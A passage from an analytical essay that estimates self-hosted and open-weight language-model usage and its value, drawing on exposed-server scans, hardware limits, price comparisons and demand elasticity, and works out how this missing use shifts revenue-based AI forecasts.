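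A useful survey would ask companies how many tokens they processed last month, and how many of those on hardware they owned or rented. Many respondents wouldn't know, but the engineers who run the servers could look it up.

### Servers visible from the internet

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models. By default it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so nobody can detect it from outside. If the owner changes one setting, anyone on the internet may be able to reach it, and security researchers can find it by scanning.

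The largest detailed scan is SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys. Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries, but saw 36% of them only once. A core of about 23,000 hosts produced most of the observed activity. Around 5,000 of those combined advanced features with high availability and were online 87% of the time on average.

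The scan shows that a server would have accepted a request, but not how many requests it handled. The number of hosts may also be too high, since home internet providers often change a customer's address, so one computer could appear as several hosts.

The most common models in the scan had 8 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that lead on OpenRouter. Of the compressed formats, 72% stored each parameter in about four bits instead of the usual sixteen, which lets a model fit in about a quarter of the memory. Llama was still the most common family, ahead of Qwen2 and Gemma 2, even though Qwen had overtaken it in downloads. People who set up a server evidently don't replace the model each time a better one comes out.

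Other researchers have found very different numbers of servers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* describes an earlier scan that found 10,600, of which only 1,500 answered a test question. More than a quarter were not using Ollama's standard port, so a scan that checks only that port would miss them. The security group Cisco Talos found 1,139 servers in September 2025 through Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. The blog post *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports that the same search returned over 25,000 in April 2026, and attributes part of the rise to improvements in Shodan. A month later, the security company Cyera estimated that there were about 300,000, according to NewMaxx's *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (2026).

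The highest of these figures is more than 260 times the lowest. Use of Ollama cannot have grown that much in eight months, so the differences must come mostly from the methods, and the figures cannot be used to measure growth.

Even so, the exposed servers are clearly a tiny part of AI use. If all 175,108 hosts were online at once and each wrote 30 tokens a second without stopping, they would produce about 14 trillion tokens a month, or 0.05% of the 30 quadrillion that Exponential View estimates for the world. Counting the text they read would raise the figure, but assuming that they never stop inflates it by far more.

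The servers that scans cannot detect could matter much more than the ones they find. A company with confidential data will keep its model behind a firewall, and one with heavy traffic will probably use software such as vLLM instead of Ollama. There is no good way to estimate the number of well-protected servers from the number of badly protected ones.

### A limit from hardware

Every token needs a chip to process it, so the number of chips should limit how much hidden use there can be. If N is the number of AI chips outside the frontier labs and large clouds, f the fraction of them that run open-weight language models, v their utilisation (the fraction of the time they are busy) and r the number of tokens a busy chip processes each second, then the number of self-hosted tokens per day is

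T = N × f × v × r × 86,400

The formula leaves out GPUs that companies rent from the large clouds to run their own models, so those would have to be added to N.

The input r is the hardest to estimate. A GPU has to read the model's weights from memory to write a token, but it can use the same read to write tokens for many requests at once, so a GPU with a hundred simultaneous users writes far more tokens than a GPU with one. Reading a prompt is faster than writing an answer because the chip can process many of the prompt's tokens together, and reusing stored history takes almost no work.

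Fireworks' published figures give a rough idea of how many tokens a professional host can process per GPU. If it spent its whole $1 billion annual run rate on GPUs at an illustrative $2.50 an hour, it could rent about 46,000. To process 40 trillion tokens a day, each GPU would have to process about 10,000 a second. The true rate is lower if investors' money pays for more GPUs, and much of the token total is probably stored history. A company that runs a model for a few dozen employees might process only a hundred tokens a second per GPU.

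The table gives the formula's result per million chips. Except for the 10,000 derived from Fireworks, all the inputs are guesses chosen to show how much each one affects the result.

| Per million chips | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction running open-weight language models (f) | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Utilisation (v) | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| Tokens per busy chip per second (r) | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
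| Tokens per month | 1.3 trillion | 97 trillion | 6.5 quadrillion |
| Compared with 30 quadrillion worldwide | 0.004% | 0.3% | 22% |

The high result is 5,000 times the low one. Tokens per second account for a factor of 100, utilisation for 10 and the fraction running language models for 5. The number of chips is unlikely to add as much uncertainty as tokens per second, because chip makers publish their sales.

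A strict upper bound would assume that every chip runs open-weight language models all the time at Fireworks' rate. A million chips would then process 26 quadrillion tokens a month, or 86% of the world total, so this bound rules out almost nothing. No download count, survey, scan or hardware calculation described here supports a point estimate of self-hosted tokens. Any such estimate would depend mostly on a guess about how busy the servers are.

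Costs make the high case less likely, at least for ordinary companies. A GPU with the table's middle values for speed and utilisation processes 540,000 tokens an hour, so renting it at $2.50 an hour costs $4.63 per million tokens. On Vercel's gateway in August, tokens from closed models cost an average of $1.95 per million and tokens from open-weight models 25 cents. To match 25 cents, a company renting GPUs would have to keep each one processing about 2,800 tokens a second, day and night. A company that cannot do this has little financial reason to rent GPUs for its own model, though it may still do so for privacy. One that already owns the hardware pays only for power and staff, so it can accept much lower speeds.

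Personal computers have even less capacity. If each ran at 30 tokens a second for one hour a day, it would take about 930 million computers to write a tenth of the world's tokens. If each written token came with ten input tokens that took almost no extra time to process, it would still take 84 million. LM Studio and Ollama are popular, but daily use on that scale seems very unlikely.

If self-hosting accounts for a large share of the world's tokens, most self-hosted tokens probably come from a few companies with steady, heavy workloads and engineers who can keep their chips fully used. A survey of 1,494 developers could easily miss those companies, and each of them might have downloaded its model only once.

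## How much an open-weight token is worth

Counting every open-weight token, including those on companies' own servers, would not show how much value lab revenue misses, because the open-weight share depends heavily on whether it is measured in tokens or spending. On Vercel's gateway in August, open-weight models had 56% of the tokens but only 14% of the spending.

Counting tokens treats a token that sorts spam as equal to one that fixes a bug in a bank's software, and if we count dollars instead, AI looks less useful whenever it gets cheaper.

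Whether dollars or tokens better measure the value of open-weight use depends on why open-weight tokens are cheap. If the models are worse or the jobs are trivial, dollars are the better measure. Tokens may be more accurate if hosts compete hard while buyers of closed models pay more than they need to.

### The $24.8 billion estimate

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence that buyers could pay less. It uses daily token counts and prices for the models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models had about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue, and their tokens cost about six times as much as open models' tokens. Yet open models, weighted by use, scored 89.6% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. Open models took 27 weeks to match the best closed score on that test in the first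 half of 2024, but 13 weeks in the first half of 2025.

Nagle and Yue then looked for closed models that an open one beat on both price and quality. For instance, Alibaba's Qwen 235B outscored OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA (75% against 67%) and on a coding test (52% against 46%). It cost 18 cents per million tokens instead of $2, but people used GPT-4.1 far more. To add up such cases, they simulated a mass switch:

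1. For each week from June to August 2025, take each closed model in use and list the open models that scored higher on a given benchmark and cost less.
2. If there are several, pick the one with the highest score, the lowest price, or the best ratio of score to price. (Nagle and Yue tried all three rules.)
3. Move all of the closed model's tokens to that open model and calculate the saving.
4. Leave a closed model's tokens where they are if no open model beats it.

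Across four benchmarks, the savings ranged from 57% to 80% of total spending on OpenRouter, with a median of 70.6%. Average benchmark scores would have risen by 14%. Applying the median to an estimated $35.1 billion world market for inference in 2025 gives forgone savings of $24.8 billion.

The percentage is more believable than the $35.1 billion figure. Nagle and Yue calculated that figure by taking Menlo Ventures' estimate of $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025 and assuming exponential growth for the rest of the year. But if the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew steadily from $6.5 billion to $30 billion during 2025, the two earned only about $15 billion that year. That includes ChatGPT subscriptions, which the $35.1 billion is meant to exclude. Google and the smaller sellers can hardly have sold enough API access to make up the difference.

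Nagle and Yue also priced all input at the full rate, although labs charge much less for cached input. This probably overstates spending on closed models for coding, where agents resend a lot of history.

They also ran the calculation in reverse. If open models had not existed and their users had moved to the cheapest closed model that scored at least as well, spending on OpenRouter would have risen by only 1.0% to 3.5%, or $350 million to $1.23 billion across the whole market. The increase is small partly because open models handled few tokens and partly because closed labs also sell cheap small models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite. Open-model users accounted for about 4.2% of OpenRouter's revenue at the time, so they would have paid roughly 24% to 84% more than they did, far less than six times as much.

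Much of the switching that Nagle and Yue thought possible has since happened on routers. Open-weight models once handled a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens and now handle a large majority of the tokens that go to its leading models. The change also appears in request counts, which long agent histories don't inflate. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly text requests on 3 August 2026, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

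American businesses have moved towards cheaper models too. Fortune (2026) reports from Ramp's data that the price they paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. Frontier models' share of use fell from 53% to 45% in about a month. Some of that use presumably went to cheaper closed models, which now offer better value. Woolf (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that at the end of July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 to 20 cents per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. Without the cut, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have beaten Luna on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost.

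### Were buyers overpaying?

Nagle and Yue treat the forgone savings as the value of everything that prices and benchmark scores leave out. In a regression on July 2025 data, they found that open models got 63% to 88% less use than closed models with similar prices and scores. Buyers' ignorance could explain the gap, but so could real advantages of closed models that the benchmarks do not measure.

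In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their own selection of agent benchmarks, but still prefer Fable for their daily work. They credit Anthropic's better tools and point out that developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test.

Mozilla's comparison gives two examples of where closed models still lead. Fable 5 is 92 Elo points ahead of K3 on a test of professional knowledge work, so under the usual Elo formula it would win about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% on a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, while DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. A law firm with long contracts might reasonably pay a lot for that difference.

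Unreliable models can also cost more per finished job. PitchBook (2026) multiplies the cost of one attempt by the expected number of attempts, which is 1/p if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. An agent task with 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens costs 60 cents on Claude Opus 5, at $5 and $25 per million. A model at a quarter of the price would still be cheaper if it needed three tries, since three tries at 15 cents cost 45 cents, though PitchBook argues that it would not.

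The argument does work once someone has to check the results. If an engineer who earns $60 an hour spends two minutes on each check, the cheap model costs $6.45 per finished task and Opus 5 costs $2.60. PitchBook adds that failures tend to repeat, because a model that misreads a task once will often misread it again.

Switching costs are harder to judge. In Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle says that people build "a whole ecosystem" around a closed model, which makes switching costly in the short run. The $24.8 billion figure does not deduct this cost.

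On Vercel's gateway, though, customers switch models often. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that models there have a half-life of six weeks. Vercel reports that Anthropic still received 65% of spending on the gateway in July, at 4.4 times the average price of other labs' tokens.

Inertia seems a poor explanation for that premium. An export-control suspension took Fable 5 off the gateway for three weeks, until 1 July. Its daily use soon returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new to it. These teams had built nothing around Fable, yet they chose it at one of the highest prices on offer.

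This doesn't rule out overpaying elsewhere. A large company that buys directly from a lab may need months to approve a new supplier, and its staff may not know what the alternatives are. Much of the use that Nagle and Yue counted as wasteful was of older closed models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They acknowledge that some of those users could have saved money by moving to a newer closed model, so part of the $24.8 billion could have been saved without switching to open models.

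### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI puts the average lag of open models at about four months, according to Mozilla. Mozilla's own estimate of 4.4 months uses data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete.

Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each era. For reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, it took 8.5 months. For agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. The time has roughly halved with each era. But closed labs were releasing a new model every 51 days on average, so an open model that matched Opus 4.5 was still behind the newest closed ones.

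The lag looks longer on tests with unpublished questions, at roughly 8 to 10 months earlier in 2026, compared with 4 to 6 months on public tests. Training for the public tests probably explains part of the difference. Faulty hosting may explain some of the rest, since testers often run open models through third-party hosts to keep their questions private.

A lag of a few months justifies a discount, but probably not an eightfold one. Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest GPT-4-level model fell about 60-fold in 45 months. At that rate, the price of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 1.4 in four months and 2.5 in ten. Prices at some other levels of ability have fallen faster, which would justify a larger discount.

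### Where the price gap comes from

In July, tokens from closed models on Vercel's gateway cost on average six times as much as tokens from open-weight models. Part of this gap comes from the mix of tasks. In coding, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending. Vercel concludes that DeepSeek and Claude Opus "were never competing", because buyers first decide what level of model a task needs and then choose on price within that level.

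Comparing models within a level removes most of this effect. At the cheap end, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano cost 2.7 times as much as DeepSeek's V4 Flash. At the expensive end, the average Anthropic token cost at most 3.2 times as much as one from Kimi K3 or GLM 5.2. Mozilla's list prices for 1 September are consistent with this. On a general index of ability, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price, and two points behind Fable 5 at 30% of the price. So closed models cost about three times as much as roughly comparable open ones, and the different mix of tasks accounted for the other factor of two.

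Competition between hosts explains some of the threefold gap. In 2025 only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5, while 16 companies sold DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter. Claude Sonnet 4 had five sellers, but they all charged the same price. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) recorded 732 price changes on OpenRouter in the 90 days to 19 November 2026, and 97% of them were for open-weight models.

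Dubach (2026), in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, reports that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33% in 2025. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, so at 33% customers pay about 1.5 times those costs. This is a rough guide to a closed lab's margin. It covers OpenAI's whole business, and the margin on API sales could be quite different.

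| Source of the gap | Rough size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Task mix | 2 times | Overall gap of 6, divided by a gap of about 3 between comparable models |
| Developer margin | 1.5 times | OpenAI's gross margin in 2025 |
| Capability | 1.4 to 2.5 times | A lag of 4 to 10 months |
| All three multiplied | 4.2 to 7.5 times | Actual gap in July: 6 times |

The good fit is partly luck, because every input is rough. The table also leaves out token accounting, which could raise or lower the result.

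Cached input has the largest effect. Claude Opus 5 charges $5 per million tokens for new input, 50 cents for cached input and $25 for output. Suppose two customers each use a million tokens, of which 20,000 are output. The customer with no cached input pays $5.40, nearly four times the $1.43 paid by the customer with 90% of its input cached, ignoring any charge for storing the cache. Databricks applies the lower cache rate when it calculates spending. A dataset that ignored that rate would make agents look far more expensive than they are.

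Reasoning tokens have a similar effect on the price of an answer. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, the customer pays for 5,500, so an answer can be expensive even when the price per token is low. Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, also differ in how many tokens they produce from the same text. If open-weight models used 30% more tokens for the same work, August's price ratio of 7.8 per token would be 6 per job.

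### What happens to use when prices change

If open-weight models vanished, some of their users would pay closed prices and others would stop. How many would stop depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If use goes from Q₁ to Q₂ while the price goes from P₁ to P₂, the elasticity is

ε = −ln(Q₂/Q₁) / ln(P₂/P₁)

At an elasticity of 2, a 1% price cut raises use by about 2%, so total spending rises. At 1, the extra use offsets the lower price and spending stays the same, and below 1, spending falls.

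EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) uses OpenRouter's data to compare the weeks of 5 January and 16 November. Paid tokens rose 44-fold, spending rose 7.6-fold and the average price fell 83%, which gives a price elasticity of about 2.2. OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to 16 November. In the latest four weeks, tokens rose 39% and spending did not grow, which implies an elasticity of 1.

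Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes the elasticity as falling "ever closer to zero", but flat spending implies an elasticity of 1. If the elasticity were zero, the 83% fall in price would have reduced spending by 83%.

Ramp's business customers show a similar pattern over a different period. Their token use rose 11.1-fold and their spending 4.7-fold (Tunguz, 2026, *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*), which works out to an elasticity of 2.8.

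None of these numbers isolates the effect of price. Models improved during 2026, new customers arrived, and the average price fell partly because people chose cheaper models. If OpenRouter's paid use would have grown tenfold even at constant prices, lower prices account for only the remaining factor of 4.4, and the elasticity was 0.84. The fall from 5.5 to 1.2 may therefore mean that demand was growing more slowly, not that buyers had become less sensitive to price.

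A temporary discount comes closer to an experiment. OpenAI cut the prices of its Luna and Terra models from 27 July to 14 August but kept Sol at list price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, but only 1.1-fold for Sol, so general growth can't explain much of the increase in the discounted models. But most of the share OpenAI gained came from other labs, which means many customers were moving existing work to a cheaper seller. Use of one model responds to its price much more strongly than total use responds to prices overall.

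If demand has a constant price elasticity ε, multiplying the price by k leaves a fraction k^(−ε) of the original use. In August, closed-model tokens cost 7.8 times as much as open-weight tokens. If open-weight prices rose by that factor, 8.5% of open-weight use would remain at an elasticity of 1.2, and 18% at 0.84. Prices on OpenRouter fell nearly sixfold during the year, so a 7.8-fold change is not absurdly far outside the range of the data. The calculation does assume that users have no cheaper alternative than the average closed model.

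### Three ways to value a missing token

Take again the example in which Vercel's customers spent $86 on 44 million closed tokens in August and $14 on 56 million open-weight ones.

The simplest method values each token at the price paid, which gives open-weight models 14% of the total. The result can be compared directly with lab revenue, but a change in price counts as a change in usefulness. Mozilla notes that DeepSeek raised its output prices by between 2.3 and 4.6 times on 16 August, so this method would assign a higher value to the same answers from that date.

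Another method values each token at the price of a closed substitute. It has a well-known precedent in open-source software, which companies use without paying for it. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates that rewriting the most widely used open-source code once from scratch would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that used the code had to write its own replacement, the cost would be $8.8 trillion. The larger estimate is about 2,000 times the smaller one for the same software, and it assumes that every company would pay for a replacement, when many would share the cost or do without. Nagle and Yue cite this work as the model for their reverse calculation.

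If the substitute is the average closed token, at about $1.95 per million, the 56 million open-weight tokens are worth $109. Adding the $86 for closed models gives a total of $195, of which 56% is open-weight. This matches the open-weight share of tokens because the method gives every token the same price. Anyone who measures the missing use in tokens therefore assumes that each open-weight token replaces an average closed one.

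That is too high for two reasons. First, the average closed token is usually the wrong substitute, since someone who lost access to V4 Flash would probably move to GPT-5-Nano or Luna, not to Claude Opus. Pricing open-weight tokens at 2.7 to 3.2 times what they cost, as in the comparison within levels, makes their share of the value 31% to 34%. Raising their price by 24% to 84%, as Nagle and Yue's reverse calculation implies, makes it 17% to 23%. Second, a lot of the use would disappear at closed prices because the work isn't worth that much to the user.

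Willingness to pay, the most a user would give for a token before going without, deals with the second problem. Closed prices can serve as a ceiling, so that a token counts at the closed price if the user would pay it and at the user's own limit otherwise. If S is open-weight spending, the value is

V = S × [1 + (1 − k^(1−ε)) / (ε − 1)]

With S = $14, k = 7.8 and an elasticity of 1.2, V is about $38, or 30% of the total. The share falls to 26% at an elasticity of 1.6 and rises to 36% at 0.84.

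| How to value open-weight tokens | Open-weight share of value, August |
|---|---|
| Price paid | 14% |
| Closed model with at least equal benchmark scores (2025 price difference) | 17–23% |
| Willingness to pay, up to the average closed price | 26–36% |
| Closed model at a similar level (July price difference) | 31–34% |
| Average closed token | 56% |

The evidence favours a share between 14% and a little over a third for this gateway. The best figure within that range depends on how good a substitute the cheap closed models are.

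The true value could fall outside the range, because the ceiling leaves out any value a token has above the closed price. If a 60-cent agent task saves an engineer an hour, the user gains far more than 60 cents. Such gains may be larger for closed models, which do more of the demanding work, and counting them could push the open-weight share below 14%. But some open-weight use has no closed substitute at any price, such as Hugging Face's analysis of the attack code, which leading closed models blocked.

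Valuing self-hosted tokens requires one more assumption, because nobody pays for them individually. The price a hosting company charges for the same model is a reasonable stand-in, since the user could have bought the tokens there. A company that spends more than that to run the model itself for privacy presumably values the tokens above that price, while one that self-hosts because it has already paid for the hardware may value them at much less.

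## How the missing use biases a revenue-based forecast

Open-weight models had between 14% and 56% of the value on Vercel's gateway in August, depending on how one values a token. The difference between those estimates shifts a forecast by only months if the share stays constant, but a share that changes quickly can bias it much more.

Percentages from a gateway are illustrations rather than market estimates, because routers attract people who like to switch models. Routers also handle a small share of the market. Even OpenRouter, which carries far more traffic than Vercel, captured only about 1% of world inference spending in 2025, according to MIT Sloan.

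### A missing share that stays the same

Suppose the labs record revenue R and a share u of the total value is missing. Then R is a fraction 1 − u of the total, so

total value = R / (1 − u)

If the labs take in $100 billion, the total is $116 billion when u is 14% and $227 billion when u is 56%.

In You and Bye's extrapolation, revenue that grows by a factor g each year takes ln(W/R) / ln(g) years to reach a threshold W. To find when the total value gets there, replace R with R / (1 − u):

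T = ln(W/R) / ln(g) + ln(1 − u) / ln(g)

The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the threshold arrives earlier, by

−ln(1 − u) / ln(g) years

This correction follows by algebra from You and Bye's extrapolation and the definition of u, though they do not make it themselves. The months in the table follow from the correction.

| Missing share u | Where the share comes from | Revenue grows 2.4 times a year | 3 times a year | 10 times a year |
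|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Vercel, August, price paid | 2.1 months earlier | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 30% | Vercel, August, willingness to pay | 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 56% | Vercel, August, tokens | 11.3 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| 70% | Vercel, September, tokens | 16.5 | 13.2 | 6.3 |

The correction does not depend on the threshold W, so it is the same for $1 trillion as for $100 trillion. It is smaller when revenue grows fast, because the growth soon covers the missing amount. The missing share u has to be 1 − 1/g to move the date by a full year, which is 67% if revenue triples every year and 90% if it grows tenfold every year.

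Uncertainty about revenue growth affects the forecast more than most of these corrections do. If revenue grows by a factor of 2.4 a year instead of 3, You and Bye's date comes 19 months later, and both rates are consistent with some of the labs' growth in the past three years.

The table slightly understates u because it treats all closed-model use on the gateway as counted. You and Bye add up only OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, which leaves out Google's sales, so u for the two labs is higher than the open-weight share alone.

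### A missing share that changes

Now let the missing share go from u₀ to u₁ over a year. The total was R / (1 − u₀) at the start and is gR / (1 − u₁) at the end, so it grew by a factor of

g × (1 − u₀) / (1 − u₁)

On Vercel's gateway, the open-weight share of spending rose from just under 4% in June to 14% in August. If the same change happened across the market in a year while lab revenue tripled, the total including open-weight use would have grown about 3.35 times. The open-weight share of tokens rose from 11% in April, later restated by Vercel as 13%, to 56% in August. Under the same assumptions, that change would mean the total grew about 5.9 times using the restated figure, or 6.1 times using the original. Valuing tokens by willingness to pay, with an elasticity of 1.2, gives an open-weight share of about 11% in June and 30% in August, and total growth of 3.8 times.

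The real changes took two to four months, not a year. Nobody knows whether the whole market moved at anything like either pace.

Using the corrected growth rate in the extrapolation would probably be a mistake. At about 6 times a year, the total would reach the size of the world economy in 3.4 years instead of 6.3. If lab revenue kept tripling over those 3.4 years, the labs would be earning only about 4% of the value of AI by the end. So small a share is hard to believe, given how much buyers still pay for the best models.

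A better method is to estimate what the missing share, u, will be on the day the threshold is reached. If lab revenue grows at a steady rate g, the date depends only on u that day, not on how u changed beforehand. For example, if revenue triples each year, a missing share of 56% brings the date forward by nine months, whether the share reaches that level next summer or gradually over six years. So for someone who is confident about future lab revenue, a changing share is no worse than a constant one, as long as they use the right u.

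Nobody is confident about future lab revenue, so forecasters infer its growth from recent growth, which a rising open-weight share can lower by taking sales away. Suppose the total value of AI triples in a year while the share missing from lab revenue rises from 13% to 56%. Lab revenue then grows only 1.5 times. If the world economy is 1,000 times lab revenue at the end of that year, a forecaster who extrapolates that growth rate will expect AI to match the world economy in 16.6 years. If the total value keeps tripling each year, AI will match it in 5.5 years.

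A constant missing share of 56% causes an error of nine months, while a share that has just risen to 56% can cause an error of eleven years. The errors are smaller with the spending figures. If the missing share rises from 4% to 14%, lab revenue grows by a factor of 2.7 instead of 3, and the forecast is ten months too late. If the share is constant at 14%, the forecast is 1.6 months too late.

### Lost sales that look like a stall

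OpenAI's revenue in 2026 shows how easy this mistake is to make. It grew 35.7% in the first quarter and 18% in the second, according to 张 (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*. It grew about 50% in the third quarter, as Landymore reports, and its run rate stayed flat for the next two months. Sustained for a year, the three quarterly rates would multiply revenue by 3.4, 1.9 and 5.1, and the flat run rate would leave it unchanged, but the usefulness of AI cannot have fluctuated that much.

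Investors still reacted as though the flat run rate were evidence about the whole industry. On the day the news spread, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI, fell 12%, according to Forlini. Nvidia fell 8%, though its chief executive had also just faced a difficult Senate hearing.

Much of the missing growth probably went to competitors. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of API spending at 5.9% after the release of GPT-6.2, compared with 23.9% at the same stage after GPT-6. Forlini cites OpenRouter data showing Google's new Neon model gaining share, and adds that early users like Ergo, an open model Amazon has just released.

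A forecast based on the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic depends heavily on where customers move their work. If a company moves $100 of work from OpenAI to Anthropic, the total does not change. If it moves the work to Google, the total falls by $100, even though Google's model is also closed. If it moves to a comparable open-weight model at a third of the price, the total again falls by $100, and the company spends only about $33 elsewhere. The company gets the same work done in all three cases, so the lost revenue would reflect a stall in AI only if the company had stopped using it.

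The best way to interpret a slowdown in revenue is to check usage volume. In July, spending on Vercel's gateway rose 37% while the number of tokens rose 59%, so a forecaster who tracked only spending would have underestimated the growth in use even if nobody had switched to an open-weight model. Tokens are a poor measure of value, but if lab revenue goes flat while routers and hosts report steep growth in tokens and completed requests, customers have probably switched to other models rather than stopped using AI.

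### Thresholds that already allow for use elsewhere

Some revenue-based forecasts need no correction for this missing use. Larsen's threshold is the leading company's revenue when AGI arrives, so the comparison is between one company's revenue today and one company's revenue later, and both figures exclude use that goes elsewhere.

Larsen's upper limit of $10 trillion even allows for such use, because he puts the leading company at a tenth of world output and the AI industry at half or more, which gives the leader at most a fifth of the industry. The rest could belong to Google, hosting companies or anyone else. Anthropic had roughly a quarter of Exponential View's estimate of the market outside China in mid-2026, so Larsen was already assuming that the leader's share would shrink somewhat.

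The bias returns if the leading company's share of the industry shrinks by more than the threshold allows for. Suppose open-weight models cut that share from a fifth to a tenth. The AI industry would then reach the same size when the company was earning $5 trillion, and AGI would arrive before the company reached $10 trillion. The difference is 3.6 months if revenue grows tenfold a year and 9.5 months if it grows 2.4 times a year. Larsen's lower limit of $100 billion was not based on market shares, so there is no way to tell how much use elsewhere it allows for.

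The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) links the leading developer's revenue to a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It puts the current score at 161, rising by 15 points a year, and its method requires a guess at how much the leading developer will earn when the Automated Coder arrives. If that guess ignores a 14% reduction in revenue caused by cheap open models, it is too high by the equivalent of one index point, or less than a month of progress. Ignoring a 56% reduction produces an error of about five points, or four months. The effect on the final forecast is smaller, because the update averages the revenue method with two others. These errors were calculated with the update's formula but do not appear in the update itself.

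Missing use does make a forecast too late when the threshold is stated as a share of the economy. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 extrapolation, revenue grows 4.1-fold a year and reaches $100 trillion at the end of 2031. If revenue leaves out 14% of the total value at that point, the total reaches $100 trillion nearly six weeks earlier. If it leaves out 56%, the total reaches $100 trillion seven months earlier, in the spring of 2031.

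However, using 56% in that calculation is a problem because the figure comes from pricing open-weight tokens at what closed ones cost, while statisticians measure the size of the economy in money that people pay. This is a bit like valuing tap water at the price of bottled water and then comparing it with national income. A literal comparison with world output should use the price actually paid, which gives the small correction.

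The larger correction makes sense only if "the size of the world economy" is a loose way of saying that AI does about as much work as people do now. You and Bye seem to mean something closer to that, since they don't specify exactly how AI revenue relates to output. Before choosing u, a forecaster has to decide whether they mean the phrase loosely or literally.

### Is the missing use progress?

Even if the arithmetic is right, one could object that open-weight use is weak evidence of where AI is heading. On this view, a company that starts sorting its email with DeepSeek is adopting an ability that the best models have long had. Counting that use makes AI look bigger, but the use doesn't bring an Automated Coder any closer. Interconnects gives this objection some support, because Lambert expects the open-model economy to follow the spread of AI through the whole economy, while closed labs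 earn their money from the most demanding work.

The objection is strong against anyone who raises their growth estimate from 3 times to 3.35 times and extrapolates it. The extra growth comes from people adopting cheaper models, which has to slow once most of the likely users have them.

It is weaker if the abilities that spread are recent. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reports a gap of about four months between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch index. By that measure, a business that adopts a leading Chinese open-weight model in December gets roughly the abilities that the best American models had in August. The forecasters suspect that the index understates the gap, because a four-month lag would mean that China already had a model equal to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which seemed false to them. Even if the true lag is ten months, most of the abilities that open-weight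 users are adopting did not exist two years ago.

You and Bye ask whether each new level of ability starts its own wave of adoption or whether demand for frontier AI will saturate. On OpenRouter, the open-weight share of tokens jumped when strong models came out and then stayed up, which looks like a new wave each time. But the same people could also be moving the same work to a cheaper model, and we can't distinguish the two from token share alone.

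Wider use of existing models cannot by itself make AI as large as the world economy. You and Bye estimate that if the two labs pass $300 billion in annual revenue in 2027 and the models then stop improving, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry, which is about a hundredth of the world economy. The remaining hundredfold growth has to come from better models, or from much cheaper ones that people use for far more things. Missing use should therefore count fully in an estimate of how large AI is today, but much less in an estimate of how fast it will grow after the next few years.

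### Less revenue can mean less compute

Revenue also pays for the computers that the labs use to develop their next models. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue buys more computing power (compute), and the compute produces better AI. If cheap open models take some of the labs' income, revenue will understate progress, and the lost income will also slow that progress. A forecaster who corrected for the first effect but not the second would expect the frontier to advance too quickly.

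Competition from cheaper models puts pressure on developers' income. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, chief executive of the start-up Mill, calls the risk of companies switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". 张 links OpenAI's July price cuts partly to the progress of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that Nvidia can afford to offer powerful open models at low cost because its main aim is to sell more chips. The analyst adds that this could force Anthropic to charge less.

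In the short run, though, the labs' compute depends more on investors than on customers. OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research in the first quarter of 2026, and its gross profit of $2.2 billion could have covered only about a quarter of that. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Neither company would have to stop a training run if its sales fell by 14% next month.

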